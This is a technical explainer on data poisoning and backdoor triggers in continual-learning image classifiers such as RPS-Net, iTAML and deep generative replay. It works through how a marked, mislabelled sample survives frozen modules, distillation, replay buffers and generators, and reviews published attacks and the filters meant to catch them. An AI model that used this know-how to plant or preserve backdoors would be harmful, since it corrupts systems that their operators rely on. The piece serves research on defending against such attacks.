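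Even without any overlap, the inference path would combine the tasks' modules. In the earlier example, the attacker put a mark on some 0s and labelled them "1" in the first task. If a module on the first path has learned to detect the mark, it responds to the mark on any later image, including a 3. A marked 3 always reaches that module in RPS-Net, though it wouldn't in a network that sent each image only through its own task's path. RPS-Net's shared classifier then scores "1" alongside every other digit. New modules also learn corrections to what the frozen ones compute, so training on later tasks builds on the poisoned features.

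The clean results also show that freezing doesn't fully protect old tasks. Rajasegaran and colleagues report a backward transfer score of −0.1462, which is the average of each task's final accuracy minus its accuracy just after training. Old tasks therefore lost 14.6 points on average, compared with 46.0 for iCaRL. Part of the loss comes from having more classes to choose from, and part may come from changes in the trainable weights. Rajasegaran and colleagues still describe accuracy on older tasks as gradually rising, and call this backward transfer. The reviewer quoted above also doubted that learning new tasks caused these gains, and suggested that repeated training on the stored samples might explain them. If so, the same repetition would also strengthen the effect of poisoned exemplars.

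### Four routes for a poisoned sample

A marked 0 can influence later answers through its stored copy, the frozen modules, the distillation targets and the classifier. The account below is inferred from RPS-Net's design, and measuring the strength of each route would require a poisoning experiment. If a defender found and deleted every marked exemplar, the effect would depend on the route.

With random selection and the 4,400 exemplars used in the MNIST experiments, poisoning even 1% of the "1" class would almost certainly leave a marked image in the buffer. Training makes 100 passes over each task. If every pass uses each exemplar once, an image that stays in the buffer for four later tasks appears 400 more times with its mark and false label. Deleting the image prevents further repetitions, but it doesn't reverse any weight changes the image has already caused.

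In an ordinary network, further training on clean data may remove a backdoor by accident. *Flatness aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) describes how fine-tuning can move a model's weights out of the region where a backdoor works, and proposes an attack that makes the region harder to leave. The weights in frozen modules can't move. If the defender deletes the marked images after task one, the first path still trains during task two, and clean data may weaken the backdoor. After task two, the first path's modules are frozen, so deleting the images no longer affects them.

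Frozen weights don't guarantee a working backdoor, though. A module in layer 2 receives the sum of the outputs of all active modules in layer 1. When a later path adds a module to layer 1, the input to the frozen layer 2 module changes, which may change its response to the mark. A new module could even learn to cancel that response, but training would push it to do so only if the training data included marked images with their true labels, and deletion removes all marked images. The backdoor may therefore decay as inputs drift, but nothing in the loss specifically corrects it.

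Before each new task, the learner takes its distillation targets from its existing network. If that network is poisoned, its target for a marked 0 is "1". Replaying a stored marked 0 then reinforces the wrong answer through both the label and the distillation target.

For this reason, correcting the label is a worse remedy than deletion. Consider one marked 0 on its own, with only "0" and "1" as possible answers, and suppose that the old network scores "1" six units above "0". The defender changes the stored label to "0", so L_ce now pulls towards the truth while L_dist pulls towards the old answer. With the CIFAR-100 settings, the total loss is lowest when the new network gives "1" a probability of

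- 28% if the defender makes the correction before task two, where φ is 1;
- 54% before task three, where φ is 2.5;
- 97% before task ten, where φ is 20.

The controller that protects old knowledge would then also protect the backdoor from being corrected by a correct label. In a real network, changing the answer to one image also affects the answers to others, so the trend matters more than the exact percentages.

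Deletion avoids the conflict because distillation copies the old network's behaviour only on the images used for distillation. Unmarked 2s and 3s therefore transfer little of how that network treats the mark. Some of that behaviour could still transfer if clean images happen to contain something like the mark, or if the poison has distorted the old network's scores on ordinary images.

Results from Learning without Forgetting (LwF), a simpler learner that uses distillation and stores no exemplars, fit this reasoning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) reports that three standard backdoors planted in LwF's first task failed after two or three tasks. This suggests that distillation on clean images preserves backdoors poorly, although LwF has no frozen modules that could have preserved them.

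**The shared classifier.** The classifier has a weight for every pair of feature and class. If the first task taught the network that a certain feature, produced by the mark, means "1", the weight between them is large. This weight is never frozen, so one might expect clean training to reduce it. For a single image, the gradient of L_ce with respect to that weight is

(p₁ − t₁) · fⱼ

where p₁ is the probability that the network gives to "1", t₁ is 1 if the label is "1" and 0 otherwise, and fⱼ is the strength of the feature. The gradient of the distillation loss also contains the factor fⱼ. If the feature is absent from clean images, fⱼ is zero and so are both gradients. Rajasegaran and colleagues used no weight regularisation, which might otherwise have shrunk the weight over time. Deleting the marked exemplars therefore stops the weight from growing but may also leave it exactly where it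 is.

Real features are rarely so specific. If curved strokes or bright corners also activate the feature, training on clean 2s and 3s will reduce its weight towards "1" whenever the network scores that answer too highly. How fast this happens depends on how much the mark has in common with ordinary digits.

After deletion, the backdoor would depend mainly on the frozen modules, which still detect the mark, and the classifier, which still connects the mark to "1". Because the backdoor needs both, replacing the classifier with a new one and training it on clean exemplars would break the connection without changing the frozen modules. Continuing to train the old classifier might not break it.

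That contrast also suggests a way to measure the routes separately. *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (2024) tested a defence against backdoors on several learners with exact or generative replay, but one can't tell from an overall success rate where in a learner the backdoor survived. For RPS-Net, an experimenter could poison the first task, delete the marked exemplars after task two and track the attack success rate through the remaining tasks. A second run with a fresh classifier would test how much the attack depends on the old classifier, and a third with the first path left trainable would test how much it depends on freezing that path. Each run would need a clean run for comparison.

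## Task-agnostic meta-learning (iTAML)

*iTAML* (Rajasegaran, Khan and colleagues, 2020) came a year after RPS-Net, from a team with the same lead author, and freezes no part of the network. It still stores exemplars, but it weights every task equally in each training update, however few samples the task has left. The trained model also uses the exemplars each time it classifies an input. Both choices may give a poisoned exemplar more influence than it has in ordinary replay.

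iTAML stands for Incremental Task-Agnostic Meta-Learning. "Task-agnostic" means that the model does not receive a label showing which task a test image comes from. OpenAI defines meta-learning as learning how to learn, where an algorithm trains on many tasks to produce a model that can learn a new one from a few examples. iTAML adapts a 2018 method called Reptile, which trains a copy of the model briefly on one task and then moves the original model's weights part of the way towards the copy's.

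### Training one copy per task

The network has two parts. A feature network with weights θ turns an image into a list of features, and a classifier turns the features into scores. Each task has its own section of the classifier. In the digits example, the weights φ₁ score 0 and 1, and φ₂ score 2 and 3. During task t, the learner repeats four steps:

1. It draws a random batch from the new task's data pooled with the exemplars.
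2. It sorts the batch by task into micro-batches.
3. For each task i, it copies the current model and trains the copy's θ and φᵢ on that task's micro-batch alone, for r steps. This inner loop produces t slightly different models, Φ₁ to Φₜ.
4. It averages these models and moves the current model, Φ_base, part of the way towards the average. This is the outer update:

Φ = (1 − η) · Φ_base + η · (1/t) · (Φ₁ + … + Φₜ).

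The controller η = exp(−β · t/T) sets how far the model moves, where t is the number of the current task, T is the total number of tasks and β is usually 1. With ten tasks, η is 0.90 in the first task, 0.82 in the second and 0.37 in the tenth, so the model moves less with each task. The published pseudocode has i/t in place of t/T. Taken literally, this would fix η at 0.37 in every task, because i has reached t by the time the learner averages the models. The figures below use the formula in the paper's text.

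In the inner loop, the loss for a 1 uses only the scores for 0 and 1, and the loss for a 2 uses only the scores for 2 and 3. The loss therefore doesn't train the network to tell a 1 from a 2, even when both images are in the same batch. Comparing classes across tasks was the main advantage of replay over weight penalties in class-incremental learning, but iTAML mostly leaves that comparison to the prediction stage.

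### Predicting from a group of images

At test time, iTAML needs a group of images from the same task. The paper calls this group a data continuum. For each image, the model takes the highest score within each task's section of the classifier. It then adds up each task's scores across the group and picks the task with the highest total. Summing over many images cancels much of the noise in the individual scores.

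iTAML then adapts to the chosen task by training a copy of the model on that task's stored exemplars, usually with a single update. The copy classifies the images, choosing only among that task's classes. Given 20 images of 2s and 3s, iTAML should pick the second task, train the copy briefly on stored 2s and 3s, and label each image "2" or "3". If it picks the first task instead, it mislabels all 20 as 0s or 1s.

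### Clean accuracy, and a failed reproduction

iTAML's published results were far better than those of competing methods in 2020. The table compares its final accuracy with that of the best competing method in the same paper. BiC is a replay learner that corrects the classifier's bias towards new classes, and MS-Celeb-10K contains photographs of 10,000 celebrities.

| Data set | iTAML | Best rival |
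|---|---|---|
| MNIST, five tasks | 97.95% | 96.16% (RPS-Net) |
| SVHN, five tasks | 93.97% | 88.91% (RPS-Net) |
| CIFAR-100, ten tasks | 77.79% | 56.48% (RPS-Net) |
| ImageNet-100, ten tasks | 89.8% | 74.1% (RPS-Net) |
| ImageNet-1K, ten tasks | 63.2% | 44.1% (iCaRL) |
| MS-Celeb-10K, ten tasks | 95.0% | 87.6% (BiC) |

The network for CIFAR-100 was small, with 1.25 million parameters. Taking five inner steps instead of one raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.79% to 81.57%, but Rajasegaran and colleagues used one step because training time grows with the number of steps multiplied by the number of tasks.

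These comparisons overstate iTAML's advantage because the other methods classify each image on its own. iTAML received CIFAR-100 images in groups of 20 that it could assume came from the same task, and it identified the task more than 95% of the time. That nearly reduces a choice among 100 classes to a choice among ten. In a fairer comparison, where every method had the task label, iTAML beat Reptile by 6.9%. Without the update at prediction time, iTAML did about as well as a network given ordinary training on both new data and exemplars.

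Weights & Biases' *iTAML*, an attempt to reproduce the results, reported far lower accuracy. With the official code and considerable tuning, it reached 59.65% on MNIST, 71.24% on SVHN and 34.84% on CIFAR-100. MNIST accuracy fell from 99% after the first task to 87%, 74%, 68% and 60% after the next four. The experimenters could not find a setting for the group size in the code, and nobody answered their questions about it. If the code classified images one at a time, that might explain some of the gap, though they did not test this. The published accuracies are therefore doubtful, and the discussion of poison below relies on the algorithm as the paper describes it.

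### Equal weight for unequal tasks

Suppose 200 exemplars remain from the first task and the second task brings 5,000 new samples. In a pooled batch, exemplars make up 3.8% of the samples on average. iTAML splits the same batch by task into two micro-batches, trains a copy of the model on each and averages the copies. The first task then accounts for half of the average, 13 times its share of the batch, and each exemplar counts as much as 25 new samples.

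If two of the 200 exemplars are marked 0s labeled "1", they get 0.04% of the total weight under pooling and 0.5% under iTAML. In the formula L_current + λ · L_replay, pooling corresponds to λ = 0.04 and iTAML's average to λ = 1.

The mathematics is simplest with one inner step and plain gradient descent. Write α for the learning rate and Lᵢ for the loss on task i's micro-batch. The outer update then changes the shared features by

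−η · α · (1/t) · Σ ∇Lᵢ, summed over i = 1 to t,

where ∇Lᵢ is the gradient with respect to θ. The number of samples in a micro-batch appears nowhere, provided that Lᵢ is an average over those samples.

The published pseudocode sums the loss instead. With a sum, a micro-batch of five exemplars produces a gradient roughly a twenty-fifth the size of one from 125 new samples. Dividing by t does not correct this difference, so the exemplars are back to 3.8% of the total and the amplification disappears. The paper's proofs refer only to the loss on a micro-batch, which fits either reading. The official code uses PyTorch, according to its documentation (GitHub's *iTAML*), and PyTorch's standard function for this loss averages by default. Averaging is therefore the more likely reading, but confirming it would require checking the line of training code that computes the loss.

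Most experiments used the RAdam optimiser, which generally divides each step by the size of recent gradients. If each task had its own record of recent gradients, a small micro-batch could produce steps about as large as those from a large one, even with summed losses. If all tasks shared one record, most of the imbalance in step size would remain.

Averaging the losses would have a milder effect in the paper's own CIFAR-100 experiments than in the example, because the buffer in those experiments holds up to 2,000 exemplars in total. The next table assumes a full buffer divided equally among the old tasks. Each new task has 5,000 images.

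| During | Exemplars left from task 1 | Share of a pooled batch | Share of iTAML's average | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 2 | 2,000 | 28.6% | 50% | 1.75 times |
| Task 5 | 500 | 7.1% | 20% | 2.8 times |
| Task 10 | 222 | 3.2% | 10% | 3.15 times |

The first task's influence still declines, but only because more tasks share the average, not because it has fewer exemplars. Even if shrinking quotas remove most of the poisoned samples from the buffer, the remaining ones would therefore still carry weight. If the poisoned fraction of a task's exemplars stays the same, so does the poison's share of that task's update.

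Clean exemplars gain as much weight as poisoned ones, and a marked 0 still competes with the same genuine 0s and 1s in its micro-batch, so equal weighting does not make the false rule easier to learn. However, it makes the rule harder to forget, because new images have less influence on the shared features. In the pooled version of the example, they supply 96% of the samples that shape those features and could easily erase one that detects the mark. In iTAML, they supply half of the average, and the exemplars whose classification depends on that feature supply the other half.

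Equal weighting gives poison in the newest task less influence on the shared features than pooling would, and poison in the first task more. In task ten on CIFAR-100, the new images make up 71% of a pooled batch but get only a tenth of the weight in iTAML's average.

Small micro-batches also make the poison's effect uneven. In the two-task example, a batch of 128 samples contains about five exemplars, so usually none is poisoned. When a marked 0 appears, it makes up roughly a fifth of its micro-batch and a tenth of the whole average. The poison's long-run share is still about 0.5%, but it is concentrated in occasional batches. Taking several inner steps would increase its effect in those batches, because every step uses the same micro-batch.

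### Poisoned exemplars at prediction time

iTAML retrains the model on exemplars before naming classes, so a poisoned exemplar can still change the model at test time, whereas in ordinary replay it can do so only during training. If a group of test images comes from the first task, the model retrains on that task's exemplars. These may include marked 0s with the label "1", which would train the model further on the attacker's rule.

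The paper describes the adaptation in two ways, and the number of poisoned exemplars used depends on which is correct. The main text describes a single gradient update on a batch of exemplars, while the appendix gives the length of the adaptation in epochs, or full passes. A full pass over 200 exemplars would always include both marked 0s. A single batch of 32 would include at least one of them about 30% of the time, so the model's answer to a marked test image could vary between predictions, depending on which exemplars were drawn.

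An update at prediction time can change the model more than an update during training. By task ten, η is 0.37 and only one of the ten averaged models has changed the first task's classifier weights, so a training update moves those weights by 3.7% of the step computed from the first task's samples. An update at prediction time applies the whole step, which is about 27 times larger if the learning rate is the same. There are also no micro-batches from other tasks to pull the shared features in a different direction.

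But training consists of thousands of updates, and prediction usually adds just one. More adaptation also made little difference on clean images, where accuracy rose from 78.24% with one epoch to 78.50% with five. This suggests that the trained model is already close to what adaptation on the exemplars would produce. If so, the poison would have had its main effect during training. The evidence is indirect, since accuracy on clean images is a poor measure of how the model responds to a trigger.

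The adapted copy handles only one group. For the next group, the model starts again from its original weights, so repeated predictions do not strengthen the backdoor. Deleting the poisoned exemplars would close this route immediately.

The same dependence makes the buffer a target after training has ended. An attacker with write access could alter the model's answers right away, whereas in an ordinary replay learner the changes would have no effect until training resumed. *Continual Learning for Real-World Autonomous Systems* (Shaheen, Hanif and colleagues, 2021) lists high memory use as iTAML's drawback. The stored images are also a security burden, because they have to be kept with the model and protected wherever it is used.

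### How far the poison can spread

The separate classifier sections limit the damage, a protection that RPS-Net's shared classifier lacks. A marked 0 labelled "1" can change φ₁ but not φ₂, because only 2s and 3s train φ₂. Once the model has assigned a group of images to the second task, it cannot predict "1", whatever marks the images carry.

The barrier also prevents clean 2s and 3s from weakening any link in φ₁ between the mark and "1", because they never train φ₁. After a defender deletes the marked exemplars, only clean 0s and 1s still train φ₁, and they may leave the link intact, as clean images may in RPS-Net's classifier.

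For the model to label a marked 3 as "1", the trigger must first make it choose the first task instead of the second. One marked image among 19 clean ones will usually fail to do this. Suppose that each clean 3 scores 0.3 higher for the second task, and each marked 3 scores 1 higher for the first, the largest gap possible if scores run from 0 to 1. Four marked images in a group of 20 would not change the model's choice of task, but five would. The model would then label all 20 images as 0s or 1s, so the 15 clean ones would be wrong as well.

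Rajasegaran and colleagues calculated the group size needed for reliable task prediction, but they assumed that errors spread evenly over the wrong classes. With 17 images and ten tasks, three correctly placed images are enough by their calculation, because the other 14 should scatter. A trigger could send all 14 to the same task and outvote the three. Any attack success rate for iTAML would therefore depend on how the experimenter grouped the test images. Groups of only triggered images would give a much higher rate across tasks than groups with one triggered image each.

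None of this helps with images from the poisoned task itself. Given a marked 0 in a group of 0s and 1s, the model selects the correct task, and with it the exemplars that may contain the poison and the part of the classifier that learned the false rule.

The shared features, θ, have no protection. Every task's micro-batch trains them, so poison from the first task can shape the features that all later tasks build on. If the second task's data are clean, its classifier is never trained on the mark, so its weights for a feature that only the mark activates stay near their random starting values. A marked 3 might then be classified as a 2, but by accident rather than because the attacker chose that answer.

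Unlike RPS-Net's frozen modules, θ can also change during later tasks, which may erase the feature that detects the mark. The controller makes this less likely by slowing all changes as tasks accumulate. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* proposes an attack that exploits parts of a network that are important for classification and stay stable through later training. It targets learners that use weight penalties or replay in general. iTAML similarly aims to learn shared features that suit every task and hardly need to change, so it seems plausibly vulnerable to this attack.

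There seems to be no published poisoning result that names iTAML. The nearest candidate is the 2023 dissertation version of *Adversary Aware Continual Learning*, which proposes a defence based on a visible decoy pattern, but its abstract does not name the replay learners tested. To measure the effect of the prediction-time update, an experimenter could train one poisoned model and classify the same triggered groups with and without the update. To measure the effect of equal weighting, the experimenter would have to retrain the model on the same poisoned data, with each task weighted by its number of samples.

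## Deep generative replay and backdoors

RPS-Net and iTAML both store real images, so a defender can at least search their buffers for marked 0s. Deep generative replay stores no real images and carries only two networks from task to task, a generator and a classifier. Shin, Lee and colleagues designed it for cases where memory limits or privacy concerns rule out keeping old data (*Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, 2017).

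### Training the two networks

At the start of each new task, the learner saves a copy of its generator and classifier. The saved generator produces images of the old classes, the saved classifier labels them, and the learner mixes these pairs with the new task's real data. It trains the new classifier on the mixed images and labels, and the new generator on the images alone. It can then discard the saved copies.

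The classifier's loss is the replay objective given earlier, except that the new task has weight r and the replayed data have weight 1 − r. Researchers often set r to 1/t during task t so that every task counts equally. In the fifth task, generated images then have 80% of the weight in the loss.

The experiments below use two kinds of generator. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains the generator against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from that list. It can then turn random lists of numbers into new images. Either may fail to reproduce a rare or faint mark.

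Shin and colleagues tested how well knowledge survives copying by training five classifiers on MNIST in sequence. The first learned from real images, and each later one learned from the previous generator and classifier. Accuracy on real test digits fell only from 98.81% for the first classifier to 98.56% for the fifth. This is weak evidence that a rare mark would also survive copying, because the generator could stop drawing the mark without affecting these scores.

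Shin and colleagues also note that with a perfect generator, their method would be equivalent to joint training on all the data. If the first task was poisoned, a perfect generator would help the attacker most, because in every later task it would generate marked 0s as often as they appeared in the first.

Adding a generator to Learning without Forgetting, which normally has only new images to distil from, preserved much more accuracy on the first task. The generator might also help a backdoor survive by supplying images that contain its trigger mark.

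### One generator or several

Shin and colleagues retrain a single generator after every task. The first version learns from real 0s and 1s, but the second learns from real 2s and 3s and from 0s and 1s generated by the first. By the fifth task, the replayed 0s have been copied several times. The table shows how much of a mark remains in the replayed images if the mark survives each round of copying with probability 0.8. For comparison, the table also includes a learner that trains a separate generator for each task and never changes it afterwards.

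| Share of marks remaining during | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generator, retrained after every task | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |
| A separate generator for each task | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

With one generator, the share of marks remaining after n rounds is sⁿ, where s is the probability that a mark survives one round. After four rounds, 81% of the marks remain if s is 0.95, but only 6% if it is 0.5. The formula assumes that s stays the same, which is doubtful, because each new generator has fewer marked images to learn from than the last.

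Repeated copying also degrades ordinary image quality. Thandiackal, Portenier and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Feature-driven Image Replay for Continual Learning*, note that training a generator to match its predecessor's images produces increasingly corrupted samples over long sequences of tasks. Generators with separate parameters for each task degrade less. They would also preserve the poison better, much as RPS-Net's frozen modules might, but the defender can delete or replace the poisoned task's generator without touching the others.

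Thandiackal and colleagues' method keeps a single generator, but its discriminator compares the classifier's features for real and generated images, not the images themselves. If the classifier relies on the attacker's mark, the mark changes those features, and training pushes the generator to reproduce it. The generator could drop a mark that the classifier ignores, with little penalty. These effects follow from the design, which Thandiackal and colleagues tested only on clean data.

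*Multi-Generator Continual Learning for Robust Delay Prediction in 6G* (2025) describes an intermediate design, in which the learner has a fixed set of generators and one shared prediction network. For each new task, the learner selects one generator to update and leaves the others unchanged. Poison in a generator would therefore be copied again only when the learner selected that generator for another update.

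### Where the labels come from

*Marginal Replay vs Conditional Replay for Continual Learning* (Lesort, Gepperth and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways of labelling generated images. In marginal replay, which Shin and colleagues use, the saved classifier labels each image, so the learner inherits that classifier's mistakes. In conditional replay, the label is the class the learner requested from the generator. This avoids the classifier's mistakes, but the learner trains on a wrong label whenever an image doesn't match the requested class.

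The attacker labelled his marked 0s "1", so a conditional generator learns them as one variety of 1. Whenever it generates one, it attaches the false label, and no classifier can correct it. If the generator reproduces the 0 without the mark, the false label trains the next classifier to mistake ordinary 0s for 1s. In marginal replay, the saved classifier labels the generated images. If it labels 90% of the marked 0s "1", the other 10% return with their true label and train the next classifier to ignore the mark. A strong backdoor can therefore persist through replay, but a weak one may fade.

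Deep generative replay with distillation is a variant of marginal replay that passes on the classifier's probabilities for all classes instead of a single label. Suppose the saved classifier gives a marked 0 a 60% probability of being a 0 and 40% of being a 1. Ordinary labelling turns this into a plain "0", which works against the backdoor, whereas distillation passes on the 40%. If the probabilities were reversed, ordinary labelling would turn the 60% probability of a 1 into certainty and strengthen the backdoor.

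The two methods also differ in how often they replay old classes. A marginal generator draws classes in roughly the proportions it was last trained on. If each task adds one class and the learner mixes equal numbers of new and generated images, the first class's share halves with every later task. After ten tasks it is about 0.2%, instead of an equal share of 10%. Any poison in that class becomes rarer at the same rate, even if the generator copies it perfectly.

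Lesort and colleagues prevent this fading in marginal replay by generating more images with each task, which makes training progressively slower. A conditional generator can instead draw equal numbers of each class. In their experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small pictures of clothes, marginal replay was slightly more accurate when the learner could generate enough images. They think conditional replay mainly helps when the learner can generate only a few.

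### Umer and Polikar's backdoor attacks

After a 2020 attack on elastic weight consolidation, Umer and Polikar attacked deep generative replay, with and without distillation, in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (2021) and *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (2022). The attacker in these experiments wants the finished model to misclassify images from the first task. He leaves that task's training data clean and adds some of its images to the data of later tasks, with an invisible trigger and the false label "0". The added images make up about 1% of the data in each task he poisons.

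In the 2021 experiments, the attacker poisoned all four later tasks; in 2022, only the last task, the fifth. Both sets of experiments used a VAE as the generator and averaged the attacked results over ten runs. In rotated MNIST, each task contains all ten digits, rotated by a different angle. The other benchmarks split ten classes into five pairs. Umer and Polikar tested on MNIST in both class-incremental form and a simpler, domain-incremental form, where all tasks share the same labels. In the domain-incremental form of split MNIST, for example, the second task labels its 2s and 3s as "0" and "1".

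The table gives accuracy on the first task after training on all five. DGR stands for deep generative replay.

| Benchmark | Learner | No attack | Four tasks poisoned | Last task poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST, shared labels | DGR | 96% | 12% | 11% |
| | DGR with distillation | 97% | 11% | 11% |
| Split MNIST, shared labels | DGR | 96% | 45% | 46% |
| | DGR with distillation | 99% | 45% | 45% |
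| Split SVHN, shared labels | DGR | 63% | not tested | 14% |
| | DGR with distillation | 55% | not tested | 15% |
| Split CIFAR-10, shared labels | DGR | 81% | not tested | 40% |
| | DGR with distillation | 80% | not tested | 34% |
| Rotated MNIST, class-incremental | DGR | 73% | 9% | 8% |
| | DGR with distillation | 80% | 9% | 10% |
| Split MNIST, class-incremental | DGR | 84% | 42% | 43% |
| | DGR with distillation | 95% | 43% | 44% |

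Accuracy on the other four tasks mostly changed by only a few percentage points, so a defender monitoring average accuracy on clean images might not notice the attack.

Umer and Polikar describe the model's 45% accuracy on split MNIST as essentially random guessing, which understates the attack. They added the trigger to all the test images of 1 but to none of the 0s, because the attacker wanted the model to answer "0". The first task's test set has 980 images of 0 and 1,135 of 1, so a model that got every 0 right and every triggered 1 wrong would score 46%, very close to the measured 45%. On rotated MNIST, a perfect attack would reduce accuracy to about 10%.

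They also reported attack success rates on the harder photographs of 98% and 100% for SVHN, and 99% and 100% for CIFAR-10. The learner that uses distillation had the higher rate in both cases. The SVHN rates somewhat overstate the attack's effect. Without an attack, the two learners scored only 63% and 55% on that task, so a clean run would also have misclassified many of the triggered images. The CIFAR-10 rates are better evidence because the clean scores were around 80%.

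Poisoning one task did as much damage as poisoning four. In the 2021 experiments, the generator also trained on the poisoned images, so it could have reproduced them in later tasks. But the attacker also added new poisoned images to the last task, and the 2022 results show that this alone is enough to cause the damage.

### Why clean replay does not cancel the backdoor

Umer and Polikar call replay a natural defence of the first task against an attacker who doesn't know that the learner uses it, since the generator keeps supplying clean images of that task. Their attacker gets around this defence by poisoning images from the first task itself.

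During the fifth task, the new data have a weight of one fifth in the loss, so poison that makes up 1% of them accounts for about 0.2% of the total weight. If the generator draws the four earlier tasks equally often, generated images of the first task, which the attack targets, account for 20%. The attack still succeeds almost every time, even though clean images of the target task outweigh poisoned ones by about 100 to 1.

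The attack succeeds because the generated and poisoned images don't contradict each other. The classifier learns from the generated images that an unmarked 1 is a "1" and from the poisoned images that a marked 1 is a "0". It can fit both by treating the mark as an exception. More clean replay only reinforces the rule for unmarked images and, as with RPS-Net's classifier, may not change the response to the mark. Replay would work against the backdoor if it included marked 1s labeled "1", but a clean first task contains none for the generator to learn from.

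This may also explain why the attacker uses images from the target task. If he marked 8s instead, the classifier could learn that a marked 8 is a "0" without learning anything about marked 1s, while replay would keep training it to recognize unmarked 1s. When a poisoned 1 differs from a replayed 1 only in the mark, the mark is the obvious feature for telling them apart.

The choice makes the attack easier to notice, though. People can't see the trigger, but in split MNIST they could easily see a 1 in a task that should contain only 8s and 9s. In the class-incremental version, the false label "0" should also reveal the poison because it isn't one of the last task's classes, so checking labels against the task's list of classes would reject every poisoned sample. Both clues are less useful on rotated MNIST with shared labels, where every task contains all the digits and uses all the labels.

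### Targeted attacks without a trigger

Li and Ditzler, in *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks* (2022), tried to avoid such clues. Their attacker uses only images from the new task and does not change their labels. The goal is to make the model forget an earlier task, so the attack needs no trigger at test time.

The attack imitates the effect of label flipping. Each training step on old images with false labels would move a learner's weights in a direction that damages the old task. Li and Ditzler make small changes to new images so that training on them, even with their true labels, moves the weights in nearly the same direction.

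They tested this on elastic weight consolidation and two similar learners that penalise weight changes, and the attack was much weaker than plain label flipping. In one sequence, the model learned digits, then clothes, then Japanese characters. With elastic weight consolidation, accuracy on the digits was 66.7% without an attack. It fell to 56.3% when 10% of the later data were poisoned, and to 4.8% when the poison was replaced by an equal amount of old data with flipped labels. On rotated MNIST, the corresponding figures were 73.2%, 68.1% and 34.0%. The published results for 20% poison are less reliable, since two learners have identical accuracies and error margins on all three tasks of the first sequence, probably because of a copying error.

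*PACOL* extends the method to deep generative replay, with a GAN as the generator. The attacker poisoned the last two of five tasks and targeted the first. The next table gives accuracy on the first task. The PACOL figures are for an attacker with full access to the classifier.

| Benchmark | No attack | PACOL, 1% | PACOL, 3% | Label flipping, 1% | Label flipping, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 93.3% | 87.3% | 84.7% | 49.6% | 22.4% |
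| Split MNIST | 87.1% | 71.9% | 68.0% | 22.9% | 8.9% |
| Split SVHN | 71.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 35.5% | 20.1% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 78.3% | 76.9% | 76.3% | 76.9% | 71.9% |

According to the paper, full access to the classifier gives the strongest attack. This holds for rotated MNIST, but an attacker who knew neither the weights nor the architecture did more damage on SVHN at every poison level, and on split MNIST at 3% and 5%. Many of these differences are within the margins of error. So keeping the model secret seems to offer little protection if attackers have their own data from the target task.

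The paper also concludes that deep generative replay is more vulnerable than learners with weight penalties. On rotated MNIST, 1% of flipped labels lowered its accuracy by 44 percentage points, compared with 2 to 11 points for the others. But deep generative replay used a different type of network and started from a much higher accuracy, so its accuracy could fall further.

Plain label flipping at a rate of 1% reduced accuracy on split MNIST to 22.9%. Guessing between two digits would give 50%, so the classifier must have learned many of the reversed labels. This is surprising because a 1 with a flipped label carries no mark, so it contradicts the clean 1s that the generator supplies, and those should outweigh it by about 100 to 1.

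Perhaps the classifier can tell real images from generated ones. The replayed images are all generated, while the flipped images and the test images are real. Small flaws in the generated images could then act as an accidental trigger, so that the classifier gives the correct labels only when the flaws are present. Shin and colleagues found something similar in an extreme case, where replaying random noise with labels from the old classifier gave no protection. Alternatively, the false labels may spread through the classifier itself. If the poison in the fourth task makes the classifier mislabel first-task images, it will supply those false labels for replay during the fifth. Testing the poisoned classifier on generated images from the first task would help decide between these explanations.

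Some of the damage that Umer and Polikar attribute to their backdoor may come from false labels alone, since their attacks likewise gave false labels to real images from the first task. Umer and Polikar put the trigger on every test image from that task except those of class 0, and did not report how well the attacked model recognised the same images without it. Accuracy on the other tasks stayed high, but it mostly did under label flipping too, so it does not show that the trigger caused the damage.

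The best reason to think the trigger matters comes from the CIFAR-10 results. Flipping 1% of labels barely changed accuracy in the PACOL experiments, while Umer and Polikar's attack had a success rate of 99% or more with 1% triggered images. Photographs of a class vary so much that a hundred or so false labels may teach the network little about other images, whereas a trigger looks much the same in every image. The comparison is imperfect because the two teams used different generators, and PACOL flipped labels in both directions while Umer and Polikar gave all their poisoned images the same label.

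### Data filtering

To see how well PACOL's weaker attack evades detection, the paper tested four filters that remove unusual samples before training. One measures each image's distance from the centre of its class, and the other three are standard methods for finding outliers. In each test, 1% of a task's data was poisoned, and the filter could remove up to 5% of the data. The table shows how much of the poison each filter removed at that limit, using features from a network trained on the first task. Removing samples at random would catch 5% of the poison.

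| Filter | Digits 0 and 1, flipped labels | Digits 0 and 1, PACOL | CIFAR-10, flipped labels | CIFAR-10, PACOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from class centre | 96.4% | 7.9% | 57.6% | 4.5% |
| One-class SVM | 66.0% | 18.2% | 52.9% | 57.7% |
| Isolation forest | 81.7% | 6.8% | 59.4% | 2.6% |
| Local outlier factor | 29.8% | 7.6% | 16.5% | 2.9% |

Against PACOL, most filters did little better than random removal, and on CIFAR-10 three did slightly worse. But the one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around normal data, removed more than half of the PACOL samples on CIFAR-10, more than it removed of the flipped samples. A defender who wanted to catch both attacks would need to know which filter suits which data.

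The experiment counted the poisoned samples that each filter removed but did not retrain the learner on the remaining data. Removing 96% of the flipped labels from the digit data would still leave about four false labels in every 10,000 samples at 1% poison, and their effect is unknown. On CIFAR-10, evading the filters gained the attacker little, since 1% PACOL poison lowered accuracy on the target task by only 1.4 percentage points.

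## A generator that loses the trigger and keeps the false label

Umer and Polikar's attacker added poison in later tasks. The attacker in Kang, Shi and Zhang's *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting* (2023) instead poisons each task's data while the learner is training on it, like the attacker in the digits example. He can't see future tasks or tamper with the generator. He wants the model to misclassify unmarked images from old tasks, but only after the learner has moved on and lost access to the original data.

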